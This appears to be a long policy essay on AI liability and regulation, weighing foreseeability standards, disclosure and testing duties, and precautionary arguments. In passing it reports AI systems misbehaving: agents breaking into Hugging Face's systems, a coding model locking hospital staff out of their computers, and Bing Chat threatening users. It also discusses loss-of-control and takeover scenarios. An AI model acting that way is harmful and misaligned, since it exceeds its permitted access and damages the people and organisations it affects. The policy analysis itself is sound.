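A developer that looks hard for risks will create records of what it finds, and injured people can often use those records in court. Mukherjee and Chang cite cases in which courts accepted oil companies' documents about contamination, a manufacturer's study of breast implants, and Ford's cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto's fuel system as evidence that the companies knew of a danger. An AI developer's test reports and safety logs could be used the same way.

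A company is not always safer without records. Rane notes that in a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the defence long maintained that it did not have the data showing the cause. The claimants hired a forensic expert who recovered the data, and they won a $329 million jury verdict. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can also reduce a company's liability. A fault report is good evidence of care if later records show that the company fixed the fault.

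Companies may still test less if they must disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain why with a mathematical model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company will make $110 million if customers learn it is safe, $30 million if they learn it is dangerous, and $60 million if they know nobody has tested it.

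If the company must publish any result, testing gives it an average profit of $70 million, only $10 million more than not testing. Suppose instead that it may keep bad results secret. Customers will be suspicious of silence, so say that a silent company makes $50 million. If it tests, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, for an average of $80 million, which is $30 million more than it would make by staying silent without testing. If testing costs $20 million, the company would therefore test only if it could hide a bad result.

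Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the extra testing companies do under a voluntary rule is worth letting them hide some results. They reach the same conclusion when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference, because customers receive compensation for any harm and so do not need the information.

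The model concerns harm to customers. If a frontier model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims would never have bought it, so fear of losing sales gives the developer less reason to test for that risk. Liability can supply the missing incentive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* summarises research by Shavell, who showed in 1992 that strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether a court considers the decision to stay uninformed as well as the precautions taken.

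Insurance can weaken the incentive to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious person may prefer not to know how dangerous an activity is, even if the information is free. They might learn that it is unusually dangerous and needs expensive precautions, whereas an uninformed person can insure against that possibility as well as against the accident.

### Safe harbours and compulsory tests

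A safe harbour protects a company from some legal penalty if it meets stated conditions. US evidence law has a similar protection for repairs. An injured person generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because allowing this might discourage people from making repairs. A legislature could protect AI test results in the same way.

A blanket protection would go too far, because a developer could discover that its model gives dangerous medical advice, release it anyway, and keep the proof out of court. It would be better to protect only results that the developer acts on, for example by fixing the fault before release. Rane would allow safe harbours only in extraordinary or low-risk cases, for developers that make a special effort to share what they know.

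Rane relies more on shifting the burden of proof. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of the model's behaviour, or with independent tests on a representative sample of its real uses. This would help with the problem of proving what a missing test would have shown, because a developer that had not studied its model would have little evidence to offer in its defence.

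Parts of the proposal need more work. Rane expects a self-driving car company to publish evidence that its cars handle pedestrians badly, because the warning would reduce the company's responsibility for later accidents. But the evidence would also show that the company foresaw those accidents, and a pedestrian can do little with the warning. A representative sample is also likely to miss rare dangers. If one conversation in a million is about making a virus, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none.

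Governments can instead require particular tests, so that a company can't choose to remain ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage testing. But regulators don't know enough to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. A fixed set of tests for AI would have similar gaps, and developers would have less reason to run other tests.

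### What the model itself could predict

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts also consider what an AI system can predict. They distinguish the knowledge in its training data from the warnings it produces in use, such as a risk score on a conversation. In their view, a developer that trained a model on descriptions of a danger can't claim ignorance of it, and a developer whose system logged a high risk of emotional distress should have acted on the warning.

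Treating developers as knowing everything in their training data would make foreseeability too broad. Developers train frontier models on a large part of the public internet, which describes almost every danger anyone has thought of, so nearly every harm would count as foreseeable, however unlikely it seemed before it happened.

Logged warnings are much better evidence because they have dates and concern particular events. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on such warnings. The value of these warnings depends on how many are false alarms. If a system flagged one in every 1,000 of 100 million daily conversations, staff would have 100,000 flags to deal with each day. A court should therefore ask how serious a flag was, how often such flags were right, and whether the company had a sensible way of sorting them.

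Asking a model after an accident whether it could have predicted the harm is less useful than asking before release. The question reveals the harm, and a lawyer could rephrase it until the model's answer was yes. Models may predict badly even before the event, as Chen and colleagues found for the effects of training data. Still, asking a model to list ways its own release could go wrong takes almost no effort, so a careful developer should probably do so and keep the answers.

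### Risks that fall off the list

A company's list of risks affects how much it finds out about risks that aren't on the list. Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard uses "orphan risks" to mean risks that may matter to society but don't get proper attention in companies' safety systems.

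OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the main example. In December 2023 the company made persuasion one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework, with its own scale from low to critical. It removed persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then handled persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI included a similar risk, now called harmful manipulation, in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements.

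Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, and attributes the change to regulators in California and the EU. The EU probably mattered more, because its code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which California's list of harms leaves out.

According to Maynard, four filters determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against competitors. The risk that a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it might fail all four. The harm is gradual and hard to measure, it is unlikely to kill thousands of people at once, outsiders can't easily check for it, and a company that reduced it might lose users to a rival with a more flattering chatbot.

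OpenAI had a reasonable case for a narrower framework, since a company that tracks everything with equal care may neglect the worst dangers. Still, dropping a risk from a list doesn't make it unforeseeable. Someone harmed by large-scale manipulation in early 2026 could have shown the court the 2023 framework to prove that the company had considered the danger. But they might not have the test results that OpenAI would have produced if it had kept persuasion on the list.

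### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, plan to sell identical models to care homes, where nurses will use them to work out medicine doses. In conversations of more than 200 messages, the models sometimes confuse one patient with another. Alder tests widely and sees this happen in 12 of 400 long conversations. An engineer describes the problem in a memo, but Alder releases the model without fixing it. Birch tests only short conversations and finds nothing. Later, a patient in a home using Alder's model and a patient in a home using Birch's each receive someone else's insulin dose and suffer brain damage.

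Before release, a careful expert would have estimated a 20% chance of such an injury for each company and a loss of $20 million if it happened, so the expected loss was $4 million. The long tests cost $400,000 and the fix would have cost $600,000, so a careful company would have paid for both.

| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Responsible, because the memo records the fault | Not responsible, unless it deliberately avoided finding out |
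| Constructive knowledge | Responsible, and the memo makes this easy to prove | Responsible if the patient proves that reasonable testing would have revealed the fault |
| Duty to test long conversations | Has met the testing duty, but can still be negligent for ignoring the result | In breach as soon as it releases the model, even if nobody is hurt |

A rule based on actual knowledge produces Rane's paradox in its purest form. Birch saves $400,000 on tests and owes its patient nothing.

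Constructive knowledge gives Birch a reason to test only if injured patients are likely enough to win. The tests and the fix would cost Birch at most $1 million. If Birch expects an injured patient to have a 50% chance of proving the case, its expected liability is $2 million, so testing is cheaper. If the chance is only 10%, the expected liability is $400,000 and Birch saves money by not testing. Testing is certain to be cheaper once the chance is above 25%. Rane's presumption could raise the chance above 25%, because Birch would have to explain why it had tested only short conversations.

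The effect of a testing duty depends on which tests the legislature thought to require. If the law requires testing conversations of up to 500 messages, Birch cannot legally stay ignorant of the fault. If it requires only 50, both companies comply and only Alder knows about the fault. Birch could cite its compliance as evidence of care, although US courts don't usually treat compliance as conclusive. Alder would be worse off than Birch for having tested further, but only because it released the model without paying for the $600,000 fix.

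## The argument for limiting rules to foreseeable risks

Even a developer that searches hard for risks will miss some. Many policy analysts think the law should not restrict AI because of harms that no reasonable search would have found. Their argument is strongest with four premises:

1. People must be able to know what a rule requires of them.
2. Nobody can take useful precautions against a harm that nobody can describe.
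3. Restrictions based on unsupported fears cost people real benefits and stop them learning by trial and error.
4. When an unexpected harm does appear, existing law or a new rule can correct it in time.

If all four are true, a rule against unforeseeable harm would do little good, cost a great deal and be unnecessary anyway.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended much of this argument under the name "permissionless innovation". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he describes this as letting people experiment with new technologies and business models by default, then dealing with the harms that appear through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

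### Knowing what a rule requires

A company can't obey an order to prevent every possible harm, because it can never tell whether it has done enough. Officials could also use such an order to punish almost any company after an accident. *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025) makes a narrower complaint to Congress, that dozens of different state definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI would discourage development.

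Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, wants clear limits on officials too, because little restricts the government's power to sanction AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Thierer and a co-author objected to the "escalation of government intervention", as the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports. Relying on existing law does not guarantee clarity, since a developer could hardly have worked out from the export rules already in force which models it could offer.

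A rule can also be clear without naming a harm. For example, a legislature could require developers to record every command their agents run, keep the record for a year, and let an outside auditor read it. A company would know exactly what to do, even if nobody could predict what the auditor would find. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have worked partly this way. thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* describes the safeguards it required as mostly having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

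"Reasonably foreseeable" is a much less clear standard than a duty to keep records. When the coding model locked the hospital's staff out of their computers, three accurate descriptions of the failure led to different answers about whether anyone could have foreseen it. The need for clarity is a good argument against vague duties, but it applies to a foreseeability standard at least as much as to a well-written procedural duty.

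### Precautions against a harm nobody can describe

Bronwyn Howell, a regulation scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), points out in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) that building guardrails presumes we know which harms to guard against. The makers of a new medicine know that the people it might hurt are those who take it, and they can test different doses. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it or for what.

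Howell's example of a bad precaution is the rule requiring a man with a flag to walk in front of early motor cars. People knew that runaway horses were dangerous, so they slowed the car down, although a driver could control an engine better than a horse. The rule also taught pedestrians to watch for the flag instead of the car, which left them unprepared when the flags disappeared.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls such mistakes "targeting errors", meaning rules that are too broad and too narrow at once. Suppose a legislature worries about bad medical advice and bans chatbots from discussing drug doses. Nurses could no longer use chatbots to check their arithmetic, but the ban would not cover an agent that orders the wrong drug for a whole ward. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Howell prefers rules for specific applications.

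The premise that developers can't guard against unforeseen harms is true of precautions designed for a particular harm. Nobody can write a filter for a dangerous kind of conversation that no one has thought of. But more general precautions, such as releasing a model to a few users first or being able to withdraw it quickly, can limit harms that nobody foresaw, as long as someone or something detects them. If people slowly become dependent on a chatbot over five years, the company may never see a reason to withdraw it.

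Thierer adds that precautionary rules miss harms nobody anticipated, and that most algorithmic failures will be mundane and hard to foresee. That may well be right, but a rule limited to foreseeable risks would miss the same failures. The point supports remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as strict liability, better than a foreseeability limit.

### What restrictions cost

In 2019, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, listed ten drawbacks of precautionary AI policy, including slower development, higher prices and weaker national security. *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, by ITIF vice president Daniel Castro, similarly argues that policymakers should aim to maximise AI's benefits while managing its risks, instead of trying to prevent it from causing harm.

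These costs can include lives. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 3,000 deaths a year, and a rule delays its release by three months. The delay costs 750 lives. If the accident that people fear would kill 100,000, the delay saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.75 percentage points:

$750 / 100{,}000 = 0.75\%$

When a risk is speculative, nobody can show whether a regulatory delay would lower the chance of harm by one percentage point or by a thousandth of one. Defenders of the foreseeability limit conclude that regulators would be giving up real benefits for an imaginary reduction in risk.

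But the 3,000 lives are a forecast too, and forecasts of benefits can be as speculative as forecasts of harm. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues against a pause partly by citing a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. This expected spending shows that investors are confident, but the benefit to everyone else could be much larger or smaller.

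AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a better argument against strong controls. It points out that they burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong, and that rivals can match the best models within months. Blocking a model may therefore gain a government only a few months, which are worth little unless people use them to strengthen their defences. The essay accepts that precaution is sometimes justified, but argues that it needs stronger reasons when less restrictive measures would work.

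The burden a rule places on developers depends heavily on its type. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. The three-month delay above is substantive. A process rule, such as a duty to publish test results on the day of release, would not delay the model if the company had already done the tests.

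Complying with process rules still costs money. Howell complains that the reporting regulators want is a "massive overhead" that produces nothing useful. If the paperwork cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the level above which California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties, but 40% for a start-up with $5 million. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is fair for a frontier developer but would not be for every small firm if a badly chosen threshold covered them.

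#### Learning from mistakes

Thierer also argues that people discover most faults by using things. Engineers improve a design because earlier versions failed, so a rule that forbids failure also prevents improvement. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can never act.

Learning by trial and error is probably the best part of the case for permissionless innovation, but it depends on people finding out about the failures. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Microsoft's engineers presumably learned much more from this than other developers did. A duty to report incidents would have made trial and error work better.

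Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. A company can try 20 versions of a shopping assistant and keep the best one, but it can't do the same with a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

### Whether correction comes in time

Howell teaches decision-making under uncertainty and usually recommends waiting for more information before regulating. In Howell's view, governments can use existing laws if a disaster happens and won't have needed new ones if it doesn't. As evidence, Howell cites Stanford researchers' count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number for a technology that so many people used every day.

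Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, takes a similar view even though OpenAI's models attacked his company. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and the main task is to enforce it and adapt it to AI. Kristian Stout of ICLE (2026) likewise praised the White House's AI framework in March for focusing on harms rather than speculative risks and using existing legal institutions where possible.

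Adapting the law may be harder than Delangue suggests. US computer crime law mostly punishes people who break into a system intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but then it would face the foreseeability questions that a prosecution was supposed to avoid.

A low count of past incidents also says little about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster had been 28% on every flight, nine successes in a row would still have happened about one time in 20:

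$(1 - 0.28)^9 \approx 5\%$

Millions of safe conversations with a chatbot are good evidence that ordinary conversations are safe, but weak evidence about an attack nobody has yet tried.

#### Slow harms and fast ones

Correction works well when the damage grows slowly and someone can repair it. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 50 people a day, and it takes 90 days to discover the fault and switch the tool off. The tool will have unfairly rejected 4,500 people, or 9,000 if the response takes twice as long, but the employers can still reconsider or compensate them all.

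Suppose an attack program starts on 100 computers and copies itself, doubling the number of infected computers every hour. If defenders stop it after ten hours, it has reached about 100,000 computers. If they take 20 hours, it has reached about 100 million, unless it runs out of vulnerable ones first. Taking twice as long multiplies the damage by about a thousand. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity about six days after its agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face.

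In 1988, a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day, and Morris could not stop it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that correction by the courts can leave the underlying problem in place. A court convicted Morris under an existing law, but the weaknesses in the internet remained. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years before, and fixing them became harder as more people and companies depended on the network.

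Governments also need information to correct problems. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, agrees that the United States shouldn't base policies only on speculative fears, but it finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is behind. Howell wants the tools for dealing with a disaster to be "ready to go", so somebody has to prepare them beforehand. At a minimum, officials would need trained staff, access to the companies' test results and the legal power to stop a model, so waiting is sensible only if governments do some regulating first.

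### The SB 1047 veto

People often cite Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as an example of this argument. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and set up a state board to oversee them. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and praised other bills for regulating "specific, known risks".

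The rest of the message fits the argument less well. Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which rejects the idea that correcting harm afterwards is enough. His most specific objection was that the bill chose models by size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also have applied strict standards to very basic tasks if a large model did them.

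Later evidence supports part of that objection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers were improving models by using more computation when a model runs, not just when they train it, and that building a model of a given ability took less computation than before. A threshold based on training computation can therefore miss a capable model. But Newsom signed such a threshold into law with SB 53 in September 2025. His veto a year earlier was a judgement about one bill and did not prevent him from accepting rules about catastrophic risk. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rejected any suggestion that SB 1047 was not based on evidence.

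### Evidence-based policy is a different proposal

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. This resembles the argument for a foreseeability limit, but they also wanted the government to do a great deal in the meantime. They recommended more research on risks ranging from scams to extreme ones, studies of what developers should disclose, and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm.

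Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, would regulate AI for the effects it is having, not for those it could have. According to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), he concludes that for now "We should do nothing about AI." The article predicts that data will accumulate while everyone watches. But much of the relevant data belongs to the companies, and outsiders won't see it unless someone makes them share it.

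Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also proposed a blueprint that matches possible findings to responses in advance. For example, people could agree today that if a controlled trial shows that an AI model triples novices' success at growing a virus, developers must check the identity of anyone who asks for detailed laboratory help. Someone who expects this result next year can accept the rule, and so can someone who thinks the result is very unlikely, because they would not expect the rule to take effect.

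After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how California should proceed. The resulting California report of 2025 counts simulations, comparisons with past technologies and attempts to break a model's safeguards as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would cause enormous damage. It also reports that the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law as building on the report's recommendations. Most of SB 53's duties are process rules, as are its protections for whistleblowers.

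### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence-based policy can still go wrong because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study problems that are easy to measure, such as openly racist answers, more than they study subtle bias. Technology companies employ or fund many of these researchers. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call had undisclosed ties to industry, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies.

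Bias matters because it changes what people should conclude when they hear of no problem. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous fault. If independent testers would find and publish such a fault 80% of the time, and they report nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$

If only the developer can test the model, and such a fault would become public just 20% of the time, the same silence lowers the chance only to

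$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 26\%$

A legislator who treats both silences alike will badly underestimate the second risk.

The historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Meanwhile, according to the California report, tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, and ExxonMobil scientists had projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

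Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules, including requirements to register models, assess risks, document how to shut a model down and report incidents. They also answer the objection that such rules would lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should influence policy.

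The best reply is that tobacco and fossil fuels are examples of industries concealing foreseeable risks. By 1965, independent researchers had been linking smoking to lung cancer for more than a decade, and the US Surgeon General had confirmed the link in 1964. The companies were hiding and disputing this evidence. A foreseeability standard with a serious duty to inquire would have covered the harm from smoking. These cases therefore don't show that governments should restrict a product because of risks that no one has evidence for.

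They are also cases in which the fears turned out to be right. A fair sample would include warnings that came to nothing, like those behind the man with the flag. Bias can also exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. Townhall's article on Delangue argues that the rules large AI companies are asking for could crush their open-source competitors. If so, those companies have a reason to make AI sound frightening.

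This reply is convincing against using the two cases to justify bans, but much less so against what Casper and colleagues recommend. If companies sometimes hide dangers and sometimes exaggerate them, outsiders need to see the test results. Casper and colleagues largely agree on this with the researchers they criticise, who also want more transparency and more reporting of harm.

### Ordinary products and frontier models

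Suppose a small company sells an app that turns recipes into shopping lists. The company should expect the app to miss an allergen now and then, and test for that. If a law made it search for harms nobody had imagined, it would spend time and money and probably find nothing. If the app did cause some strange new injury, it would most likely injure a few people before the company fixed it, and those people could sue. All four premises hold fairly well here and for most AI products. The main exception is a product that repeats one mistake across a whole industry, such as a hiring tool that most large employers use.

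The demand for clear rules is just as strong for frontier models, but legislators can meet it by requiring developers to follow set procedures. Developers can't design a specific safeguard against an unknown harm, but they can limit how far it spreads. A pause or a licence requirement would deprive many people of something useful, which is still a powerful argument against either measure. It is a weak argument against making a few very large companies disclose what they know. The argument that harms will be corrected in time is weakened most, because a capable model can act quickly, millions of people can use it at once, and some of the harms are permanent.

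Several people who make this argument already treat frontier models differently. Thierer's 2022 essay allows the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are, among other things, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. In the 2025 testimony, Thierer asked Congress to override state rules for frontier models, but also to let federal standards bodies oversee the models' safety and security. A believer in permissionless innovation could regard this as a narrow exception, but it covers the models that the dispute is about.

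Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, goes a little further. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball opposes almost all AI regulation and expects existing law and the private sector to solve most everyday problems. But after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ball wrote that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work for models like it. Ball still rejects a licensing body like the one that approves medicines, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose model are too varied for one agency to handle and that the agency would have too much power. Ball wants private organisations to do much of the checking of developers' safety claims.

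## The argument for precaution

Dean Ball's exception for models like Mythos is a small step towards precaution, the view that people should sometimes guard against a serious harm before anyone can prove it is coming. Supporters disagree about how far to take this. A mild version only stops a developer from using scientific doubt as an excuse for not acting, while an extreme version would keep a frontier model off the market until the developer had proved it harmless. The OECD reports complaints that people interpret the precautionary principle in many ways and apply it inconsistently, so it matters which version someone is defending.

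### Three versions of the principle

The best-known mild version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A developer therefore couldn't leave questions about making viruses unblocked just because no one had proved that its model helps novices. It could still decline to block them if the burden of doing so far outweighed the benefit. The declaration doesn't specify who has to prove what.

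In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met in Wisconsin and signed a much stronger version, the Wingspread statement. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established. They dropped Rio's references to serious damage and to cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

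The signatories did not specify how much proof would be enough. In 2002 the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder took the extreme position that the activity should be prevented until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No frontier developer could meet that standard, because even millions of faultless test conversations cannot rule out a rare fault.

Other writers reserve precaution for catastrophes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the strong principle, proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under it, regulators who cannot put reliable probabilities on the worst outcomes would give those outcomes special weight, but would still consider the cost of preventing them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) keeps the strong burden of proof but limits it to cases in which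 harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

Ruin deserves separate treatment because nobody can recover from it and do better next time. A society that takes a 1% risk of ruin once will probably be fine. If it takes the same risk 100 times, its chance of surviving is only about 37%:

$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a careful account of when to use a catastrophe principle. He borrows a rule from John Rawls, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Always following this rule would stop people from even crossing a road, so Gardiner accepts it only when people lack reliable probabilities, the risky option could end in something unacceptable, and they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.

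The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who believes this cares a great deal about the gains, so Gardiner's rule gives them no reason to give up AI altogether. The rule fits a short delay better. If waiting six months to release a model would preserve nearly all its benefits, people might well care little about the benefits lost compared with the risk of a catastrophe.

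*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the precautionary principle spread from environmental protection to public health and then to potentially dangerous technologies in general. It argues that scientific uncertainty about whether AI threatens humanity's existence could itself warrant precautionary regulation. The EU's code of practice already mentions the principle in a recital but draws only a modest conclusion from it.

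### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it forbids every option, because restrictions create risks too. If Anthropic had released Claude Mythos to everyone in April, for example, criminals could have used it to break into banks. By holding it back, the company left many organisations without a tool that could have found weaknesses in their own systems. Nobody could prove that either choice was harmless, so the strong principle, taken literally, would forbid both. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* calls this the principle's potential "paralysing effect".

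The same problem arose over several decades with refrigerants. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that did less damage to it or none. Some of these proved toxic to laboratory animals, and many contribute to global warming. They could also cost several times as much, which made refrigerators harder to afford in poorer countries. The phase-out could still be right, but showing that would require comparing the risks, and the strong principle provides no way to compare them.

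In practice people avoid paralysis by considering only some of the risks. Someone who fears a rogue model can cite the precautionary principle to demand proof that releasing it is safe, and someone who fears falling behind China can cite the same principle to demand proof that regulating it is safe.

The usual reply is to limit precaution to harms that are grave, irreversible and at least minimally plausible. Most of the harm that restrictions cause then doesn't count against them. For example, a company that releases a shopping assistant three months late loses money, but it can earn more. However, the deaths that a delayed medical model would have prevented are also irreversible, so a defender of this reply has to count a harm as grave only if it is something like the loss of a whole society.

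Even that does not remove every conflict. Amodei worries that if democratic countries stopped building AI, authoritarian states would build it first. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be a grave, irreversible and plausible harm. Halting AI development or continuing it could therefore each lead to catastrophe, and somebody has to judge which catastrophe is more likely. A six-week delay to improve security is much easier to defend because it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

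### How plausible a harm has to be

Precaution needs a plausibility test because otherwise anyone could block anything by inventing a disaster. Someone could claim that a recipe app will lead to human extinction, or that banning it will. Gardiner therefore counts only realistic outcomes.

People normally decide whether an outcome is realistic by looking for a mechanism that could produce it and some evidence that the parts of the mechanism work. US environmental officials applied a very similar standard in 1986, when they required credible scientific evidence before calling an unlikely catastrophe "reasonably foreseeable". A precautionary principle with a plausibility test therefore brings foreseeability back, although it usually requires less evidence than a court would in a negligence case.

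Consider how three possible harms would fare:

- Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This passes easily, because agents have already carried out a smaller attack.
- A gradual loss of control, as people leave more and more decisions to AI, has a clear mechanism but little evidence behind it, so the result depends on how strict the test is.
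- A model might gain an ability that nobody has named and cause a harm that nobody has described. There is no mechanism to examine, so this fails any test, however lenient.

A careful developer could probably foresee the first of these harms, so precaution and a foreseeability standard differ in practice mostly in how they treat speculative risks, such as the gradual loss of control. Neither would have stopped chlorofluorocarbons in 1950. Once scientists proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974, a precautionary regulator would have had grounds to act at once, while one that required stronger evidence might have waited for measurements.

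*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a condition under which precaution is justified against harms that nobody has described. It considers a choice between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". It adds a residual state to the analysis, which stands for everything people have failed to describe, and gives that state a weight. Precaution is justified if this weight, multiplied by the safe option's advantage in the residual state, is greater than the risky option's advantage in all the states people have described.

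Suppose releasing a model is $10 billion better than holding it back, judging by every outcome anyone has thought of, but holding it back is $1,000 billion better in the residual state. If that state has a weight of 2%, it adds $20 billion to the value of holding the model back, which makes holding it back the better choice. If the weight is 0.5%, it adds only $5 billion, and releasing the model is better.

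This is a coherent way to allow for surprises, but the answer depends on the weight, which nobody can observe. The argument also works only if most surprises are unpleasant, which isn't obvious for a technology that has surprised people by solving famous mathematical problems. The weight could be based on experience, such as how often earlier models did something alarming that their developers had not expected. Jakub Pachocki's proposal to stop at an agreed level of perplexity depends on a similar judgement. In both cases people foresee that there will be surprises, but not what they will be.

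### The case for acting on harms not yet observed

When risks are speculative, governments may act too early or wait too long, a problem Bengio and colleagues describe as the evidence dilemma. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is a mild example of the danger of acting too early, since most new Claude models apparently fall below it. The dilemma is not in itself an argument for precaution, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

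The speed of AI progress strengthens the case for acting early. An earlier edition of the same assessment, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues in the 2025 California report, warned that sudden leaps in capability could make it impossible to reduce some risks in time. Legislation is also slow. If a legislature takes two years to respond to a test result, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, that length will double six times before the law passes. The law would then apply to models that can complete tasks 64 times as long as the tested models could.

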